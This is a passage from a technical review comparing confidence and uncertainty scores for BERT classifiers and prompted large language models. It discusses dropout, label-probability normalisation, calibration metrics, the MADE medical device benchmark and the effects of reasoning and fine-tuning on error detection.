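| MRPC | 40.5 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| SNLI | 23.3 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| MNLI | 16.5 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
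| DNLI | 53.6 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 52.9 |

Dropout's gain of eight points for the classifier trained on QQP is the largest in the table. That gain means about 81 fewer wrong labels per 1,000 accepted, but roughly 24% of the accepted labels would still be wrong on average. Few organisations could accept this classifier's labels automatically using either score.

Dropout was slightly worse than softmax on every adversarial set in the table. This fits the argument that dropout runs of one network rely on the same shortcuts. But the difference between 60.9 and 62.5 has no practical importance, because both error rates on accepted texts are above the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

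Two alternatives did slightly better than softmax on adversarial text in Varshney and colleagues' tables, although their paper says that every alternative was worse. Label smoothing reduced the AURC from 32.4 to 31.7 after training on SNLI, and dropout reduced it from 33.7 to 33.1 on a task of finding answers in a passage. The tables still support their broader conclusion that no method was clearly better than softmax across familiar, new and adversarial text.

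Khallaf and Sharoff found stronger evidence for dropout. They tested their classifier on sentences from Wikipedia and Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and on Simplext, a set of Spanish news texts with simplified versions. The training data contained no Catalan or Spanish. With no texts rejected, the macro F1 score fell to about 0.68. The table gives the change in percentage points after rejecting 5% or 15% of the texts.

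| Test set | Softmax, 5% | Dropout average, 5% | Distance, 5% | Softmax, 15% | Dropout average, 15% | Distance, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| French encyclopedias | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Spanish news (Simplext) | −1.8 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.2 | +2.8 | −3.1 |

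In Catalan, softmax confidence was worse than rejecting texts at random. Only 32% of the predictions rejected at the 5% level were wrong, although the classifier was wrong on about 36% of all Catalan texts. With dropout, 52% of the rejected predictions were wrong. An organisation that applies a classifier to a new language therefore has good reason to try dropout, even at 13 times the running time. In Spanish encyclopedias, the advantage of dropout was too small to justify the extra running time.

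Detecting texts from a new source differs from detecting errors, because a classifier can label many unfamiliar texts correctly. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested BERT on film review sentences. Dropout was nearly as accurate as an ensemble of three classifiers on a shared BERT, but worse at recognising unfamiliar text. This weakness matters more for a system that must refuse such text than for one that must find errors.

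### Measuring the shift

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to explain why the hybrid score helped on some datasets and not on others. They trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their ELECTRA vectors, and took its success as evidence of a shift between the two sets. The hybrid score's gain tended to be smaller on datasets where this classifier did better, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 over the eight datasets.

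Distance did much worse than softmax on the Amazon reviews, which had the largest apparent shift. This result weakens the study's explanation that the small gains are due to errors on unfamiliar texts, which distance alone supposedly handles well.

The measure of shift, an F1 score, may also reflect the sizes of the two sets. The score for Amazon was 0.75. The researchers trained ELECTRA on about 20,700 Amazon reviews and tested it on 29,600. If they compared those two sets, a classifier that called every review a test review would score 0.74, so a score of 0.75 would be almost no evidence of a shift.

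### The choice of metric

Two metrics can rank confidence signals differently on the same predictions. Khallaf and Sharoff used Kendall's τ to measure how far their metrics agreed. It is the share of pairs of results that two metrics order the same way, minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders.

| Metrics | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
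|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and normalised AURC | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| AUROC and F1 after rejecting 5% | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AUROC and ECE | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| ECE and F1 after rejecting 5% | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better, so strong agreement between them would give a correlation near −1. The actual correlations are close to zero, which supports the argument that calibration and error ranking are separate properties. The evidence is a little less direct than it looks, because the study also calculated ECE for distance scores, which are not probabilities, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1.

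The more important finding for users is that AUROC was only weakly linked to the F1 score after rejection. In French, the isolation forest had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for softmax confidence. Yet rejecting 5% of the texts raised F1 by 1.7 points with the isolation forest and 2.1 points with softmax. AUROC depends on how all the texts are ranked, but the F1 gain depends only on which texts fall in the bottom 5%.

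The study also seems to interpret one of its metrics backwards. Its tables list areas under the risk-coverage curve of 0.72 to 0.95, with lower values presented as better. For a classifier that is wrong on 18% of texts, even the worst possible ranking would give an area of about 0.49. The area also rises with AUROC in all five languages, whereas an area that measured risk should fall. The figures therefore look like average accuracy, for which higher is better. This would help explain why the local outlier factor seemed to do well on this metric but barely improved the F1 score.

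Which score works best can also depend on the share of texts rejected. On familiar Arabic text, dropout variance gave a larger gain than softmax at 5% rejection (2.3 points compared with 1.5), but a smaller one at 10% (3.1 points compared with 3.4). On the Spanish encyclopedias, the local outlier factor was the best score at 5%, but the dropout average beat it at 15%.

### Tuning and small numbers of errors

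Softmax confidence has no settings to adjust, which is an advantage when the texts change. The hybrid score has three settings, which may suit the held-out texts but not later ones. SelectiveNet, a method from image classification, trains a separate part of the network to decide what to reject. It needs a new model for each coverage level, and in the 2023 tests it never beat softmax confidence. At 80% coverage on ParaDetox, it left an average of 18.5 errors among the accepted texts, compared with 11.2 for softmax confidence.

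Testing many methods also makes it more likely that the best result is partly luck. The 2022 study of ELECTRA and DeBERTa reports about 40 combinations of score and training method for ELECTRA alone, then compares the best result from each family on the same test sets, so its leading figures are probably somewhat too optimistic. The consistent improvement over softmax across three tasks and two models is better evidence than any single figure.

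Many of these tests contain too few errors to distinguish between scores that perform similarly. MRPC has about 400 test pairs, so dropout's advantage of 1.3 percentage points at 20% review amounts to five errors. On Simplext, 5% of the test set is 17 texts. On average, nine of the 17 texts rejected using dropout were misclassified, compared with two to three using softmax. This gap is wide, but the sample is very small.

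A fair comparison of two confidence scores can take hundreds of classifier errors. Suppose one score flags 55% of the errors for review, another flags 50%, and the two disagree on a fifth of the errors. With N errors, the expected difference in the number flagged is 0.05N, and its standard deviation is roughly √(0.2N). The expected difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations only when N is above about 300, which requires about 3,000 labelled test texts if the classifier is wrong on 10% of them.

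## Confidence in large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text without a classification layer. The user writes a prompt containing the text and the allowed labels, and the model generates a label. Softmax gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary rather than to each label, so the user has to derive the label's confidence, usually from the probabilities of the label's tokens, agreement between repeated answers, or a number that the model writes beside its answer.

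### From token probabilities to a label's confidence

A generative model produces one token at a time. If a label consists of the tokens a₁ to a_M, its probability after the prompt is

P(label) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(a_M | a₁, …, a_(M−1)).

A language model always gives some probability to answers that aren't labels, such as "This story is about". *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each label's probability by the total for all allowed labels. If every label is a single token, this gives the same result as softmax over the labels' logits.

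The result depends on the labels' names. Suppose a model reads a story about the sale of a football club and gives the single-token labels "Business" and "Politics" probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows how renaming the third label changes the result.

| Sport label | Its probability | Confidence: sport | Confidence: business | Confidence: politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sport", one token | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
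| "Athletics", two tokens multiplied | 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| "Athletics", geometric mean of the tokens | √0.076 = 0.276 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

When "Athletics" is used as the label for sport, the prediction changes to business because the model rarely uses that word for a news section. Some systems take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long labels aren't at a disadvantage, and here that changes the prediction back to sport. Under that method, the confidence in sport rises from 0.28 to 0.58 only because the tokeniser splits "Athletics" in two. If the word were a single token with the same probability of 0.076, the geometric mean would change nothing.

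Dividing a label's probability by the total for all the labels can make confidence scores much better at detecting errors. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* on yes-or-no questions about a passage. It raised the error-detection AUROC of a small Gemma 3 model from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.79. They describe the benefit as consistent, but it was close to zero for GLM-4, and a larger Qwen3 model did slightly worse with it on the same questions.

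Even normalised label probabilities can be very poor before any adaptation. Estienne and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on five datasets with between 2 and 77 labels. The model's labels were better than those from a baseline that always chose the most common label. But on four of the five datasets, its probabilities had a worse cross-entropy than a baseline that used each label's frequency as its probability.

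Temperature scaling often helped little, and the "Athletics" example suggests why. Scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so no temperature can move sport back above business. Adding 1.37 to the logarithm of the "Athletics" probability multiplies that probability by about 3.95 and restores the original confidences. Estienne and colleagues found that fitting such a constant for each label, together with a temperature, worked significantly better than fitting a temperature alone.

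Confidence can be measured without token probabilities by checking how often a model's answers agree. The model answers the same prompt several times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of answers that give the label. With five answers, only a few scores are possible, so many texts get the same score. If the model gives a label 90% of the time, all five answers will match that label in 59% of cases. If it gives the label 70% of the time, all five will still match in 17% of cases.

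A stated confidence is easier to obtain, since the user only has to ask for a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the calculation makes it match the model's accuracy.

### Medical device reports with 1,154 labels

*MADE* compares all three kinds of score on reports of medical device problems published by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its 1,154 labels form three levels, from broad to specific, and cover both faults in the device and harm to the patient. A report has about nine labels on average. The training reports date from 2015 to 2023 and the test reports from July 2024 to June 2025, so a model is less likely to have seen the test reports in pretraining.

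The benchmark covers more than 20 models in four groups. Models in the first group have a classification layer, as BERT does, and those in the second were fine-tuned to write the label codes as text. The other two groups were not fine-tuned. Their prompt contained the label list and ten similar reports with their labels, and one group answered directly while the other reasoned in writing first.

The rejection score measures how well uncertainty ranks reports by error. It is based on how closely the predicted labels match the correct ones in the reports that remain as the most uncertain are removed. The score is the improvement over random removal divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve, so a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The table gives the median for each group on 10,288 test reports. The F1 scores give every label equal weight. The rarest labels are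 those on fewer than one in 10,000 training reports.

| Approach | F1, all labels | F1, rarest labels | Rejection score | Range of rejection scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, classification layer | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.38–0.52 |
| Fine-tuned to write labels | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Prompted, direct answer | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Prompted, reasoning first | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05–0.34 |

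Fine-tuning a model to write labels gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates. In five matched pairs of models, it gave rejection scores 0.02 to 0.16 higher than using a classification layer, but F1 scores 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The highest rejection score, 0.63, came from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

*MADE* reports the best of five token-based scores for each generative model, but one of the five, token entropy, averaged 0.58 by itself, so this selection doesn't explain the generative models' lead. The classification-layer models produce a separate entropy for each of the 1,154 labels, and a different way of merging these into one score per report might narrow the gap. Small differences deserve little weight, since one Llama model has a rejection score of 0.60 in the main results and 0.70 in an appendix.

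Reasoning helped with rare labels but damaged the uncertainty scores. Three sizes of Qwen3 allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Qwen3 model | F1, rarest labels: direct | F1, rarest labels: reasoning | Rejection score: direct | Rejection score: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30 billion | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 235 billion | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

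GPT-5 did best on the rarest labels, with an F1 of 0.34, and tied for the best overall F1 at 0.54. OpenAI's service doesn't provide GPT-5's token probabilities, so the model has no rejection score.

*MADE* leaves the cause of the weak uncertainty open. A likely one is that the model has usually settled on its labels by the time it writes them. If r stands for a possible piece of reasoning, then

P(label | text) = Σ_r P(r | text) × P(label | text, r).

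The token probabilities of one answer give only the last factor, for one r. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to one label in 60% of attempts and to another in 40%, and the model then writes the chosen label with a probability of 0.99. Each attempt has a confidence of 0.99, although a new attempt would often give a different label. Agreement between attempts should reveal this, but *MADE* tested agreement only on two models that answer directly.

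For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and the largest Qwen3, agreement between five answers had rejection scores of 0.57 and 0.51. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, scored slightly higher, at 0.60 and 0.54. Multiplying the two measures gave 0.61 and 0.57, a small gain over entropy alone that took several times the computation.

Stated confidence scored 0.00 and 0.01, no better than removing reports at random. Combining it with agreement scored 0.36 and 0.28, lower than agreement alone. The models had to write their labels and confidence numbers in one answer, following a sample answer with values such as 0.92 and 0.50. Asking about each label in a separate question might work better.

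*MADE* also concludes that all the models are markedly underconfident, but its calibration measure can't show that. The measure is 1 minus the average confidence in labels that are correct, so a model that gave every label a confidence of 1 on every report would have no error. A perfectly calibrated model could have a large one. If a label applies to half of a group of similar reports, the calibrated confidence is 0.5, which the measure counts as an error of 0.5.

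### Good ranking among scores close to 1

Xie and colleagues tested five models on seven tasks, four of which have fixed labels: news topics, yes-or-no questions, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense. On these four tasks, the normalised label probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86. Four of the models had an ECE of at least 10% on every one of these tasks, while GLM-4's ECEs ranged from 1.6% to 8.6%.

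Xie and colleagues sorted the smaller Qwen3 model's yes-or-no answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. The least confident group had a mean confidence of 0.94 and was right 55% of the time. The mean confidence in each of the other nine groups rounded to 1.000, but accuracy rose steadily across them from 65% to almost 100%. A threshold of 0.99 would accept nearly everything in those nine groups, including the 12% of answers that were wrong. Accepting only the most confident half would cut the error rate to 3%. Using such scores therefore requires storing them unrounded, or keeping the logits, and choosing the threshold by the share of answers to accept.

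They then trained this model further on the same questions in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss on correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model's own answers when they are right. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table shows their results averaged over the four tasks with fixed labels.

| Further training | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
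|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 16.5% | 0.79 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.3% | 2.2% | 0.86 |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 13.9% | 0.78 |
| DPO | 12.5% | 12.0% | 0.79 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE and hardly changed the AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that the two methods made confidence less reliable. The ECE fell because the model made fewer errors, but it was still almost as high as the error rate, which means the model remained nearly certain of every answer. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more reinforcement learning doesn't fix the confidence scores. The experiment is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the problem.

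They attribute the success of supervised fine-tuning to the cross-entropy loss. But BERT became overconfident when trained with the same loss for many epochs on small datasets, so the short training here, about one and a half passes through 35,000 examples, probably helped too.

Estienne and colleagues got the opposite result by training until the loss stopped falling, on between 32 and 2,464 texts. Fine-tuning greatly improved the labels but left the probabilities overconfident, as Fonseca and colleagues also found for fine-tuned large models. Their remedy avoids giving up scarce training data:

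1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled texts.
2. Fit the temperature and the constants for each label on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the texts.
4. Apply the correction from step 2 to the new model.

The method assumes that both fine-tuned models are overconfident in about the same way. In the paper's tests, it gave the best probabilities and the best labels.

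### Confident errors when the labels are part of the input

In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) counted the errors that two systems, Jev and Laya, made at a confidence of 0.8 or more. Jev is a commercial service from TypeSafe, which hasn't disclosed how Jev works. Laya is built on the large version of ModernBERT and has about 421 million parameters, so it is closer to BERT than to a generative model. Both read the label names along with the text, as a prompted language model does, and Joy trained neither on the test tasks. MASSIVE contains requests to a voice assistant, classified under 60 labels, and the CLINC150 sample contains only supported requests.

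| Dataset | System | Accuracy, all texts | Texts scored 0.8 or more | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (500 texts) | Jev | 72.2% | 169 | 13 (8%) |
| CLINC150 (1,000) | Jev | 91.0% | 849 | 28 (3%) |
| MASSIVE (1,000) | Jev | 83.3% | 735 | 43 (6%) |
| TREC (500) | Laya | 28.8% | 127 | 65 (51%) |
| CLINC150 (1,000) | Laya | 23.1% | 145 | 39 (27%) |
| MASSIVE (1,000) | Laya | 23.8% | 89 | 27 (30%) |

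If the scores are well calibrated, at most about 20% of these predictions should be wrong. Jev stays well within that limit, although its 28 confident errors on CLINC150 are almost a third of all its errors there. Laya exceeds the limit on every dataset. Its ECE on MASSIVE is still only 4.6%, because few of its predictions there score that high. Laya's rate of confident errors may be partly due to its software, which raises the scores by using a temperature of 0.5 when there are more than ten labels.

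A large language model reads the labels as text, so its answer also depends on how the prompt presents them. Joy shuffled the label list four times for 30 texts from each dataset. Jev's prediction changed in 6% of comparisons on CLINC150 and MASSIVE and in 20% on TREC, while Laya's changed in more than 60% on all three. A BERT classifier can't make this error, because its labels are fixed positions in the output.

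Splitting the decision into steps can do more damage. Jev gave "can you help me pay my electricity bill" the correct label, "pay bill", with a confidence of 1.00. When Joy asked for a broad category first, Jev chose "utility", presumably because the request mentioned electricity, and gave "banking" a probability of zero. CLINC150 files bill payments under banking, so multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gave the correct label a probability of zero. Over the whole CLINC150 sample, combining the steps in this way cut Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1%.

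### Which scores hold up on new kinds of text

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained BERT and a small Qwen2.5 model on about 1,000 sentences from company filings to find the names of people, organisations and places. They then tested both models on other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. The table gives the error-detection AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

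| Model and score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, softmax confidence | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of the name | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, agreement between five answers | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of the entity type | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

BERT's softmax confidence and the probability of Qwen2.5's whole output were the best scores on filings but lost their advantage on the other texts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the whole-output score fails because most of the output is formatting. In a 20-token answer, for example, 18 tokens might be brackets and field names with probabilities of almost 1, while the other two spell a doubtful name with a probability of 0.3 each. The geometric mean would be 0.89 over the whole output but 0.3 over the name alone. The whole-output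 score declined similarly for a larger Qwen2.5 model, which was trained once, but on tweets all of that model's scores were about equally weak.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5, the weaker model, gives more useful uncertainty estimates on new kinds of text. But ranking its answers better by certainty doesn't make it the better choice. On news, 31% of the names it extracted were correct, and discarding the least certain 40% raised this to 41%. BERT reached 39% without discarding any, although the two figures come from slightly different scoring rules.

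Agreement among the five answers was far better calibrated than the token probabilities, with an ECE of 10% to 12% compared with 36% to 41% for the probability of the name. But on news and tweets, the names on which all five agreed were less reliable than some with fewer votes, because the model tended to label any prominent capitalised word as a name in every answer.

No score made the results reliable on tweets, where about 95% of sentences contained at least one error. On filings, accepting only the 40% of sentences with the highest name probabilities cut the share with an error from 34% to below 2%.

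These results apply only partly to whole-text classification. The probability of the entity type, the closest equivalent to the probability of a label, was almost useless here, probably because the model's uncertainty was mostly about which words formed a name. Xie and colleagues found that label probabilities gave much better ranking when the label was the whole answer.

### What carries over from BERT

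Shortcuts still cause confident errors in much larger models. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) used sentence pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. In Japanese, "only Taro came" and "Taro did not come" can differ by a single particle. Mikami and Yanaka measured confidence by applying softmax to the logits of the three possible answers. Wrong answers generally had lower confidence than right ones. But out of 5,737 pairs, a model with 70 billion parameters gave 96 wrong answers with confidence above 0.95, and two other models gave 214 and 262. More than 60% of these errors involved either similar-looking pairs or presuppositions. For example, "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone else came.

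Rewording the text may not reveal such errors. Mikami and Yanaka also tested versions of each pair with different names and other content words. On presupposition problems, one model was right only 34% of the time, but its answers to two versions of the same problem matched 92% of the time. The model usually repeated its mistakes across versions, as BERT models with different random seeds did.

Calibration is also distinct from error ranking in large language models, and long training on few texts can make them overconfident too. For models that answer directly, a score computed from the token probabilities takes little compute and is still hard to outperform, except with predictors trained on known errors, such as the one that tracks a prediction through the layers.

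Other findings from BERT apply less well to prompted models. Temperature scaling corrects much of BERT's miscalibration on familiar text, but a prompted model may also need a separate correction for each label, because it is biased towards some label names. The advice to start with softmax confidence also fails for models that reason before answering, at least on the medical device reports. Unlike a BERT classifier's scores, a prompted model's scores can change without retraining if the label names, the order of options or the output format change. A threshold chosen on labelled texts is therefore valid only for the exact prompt that produced the scores.
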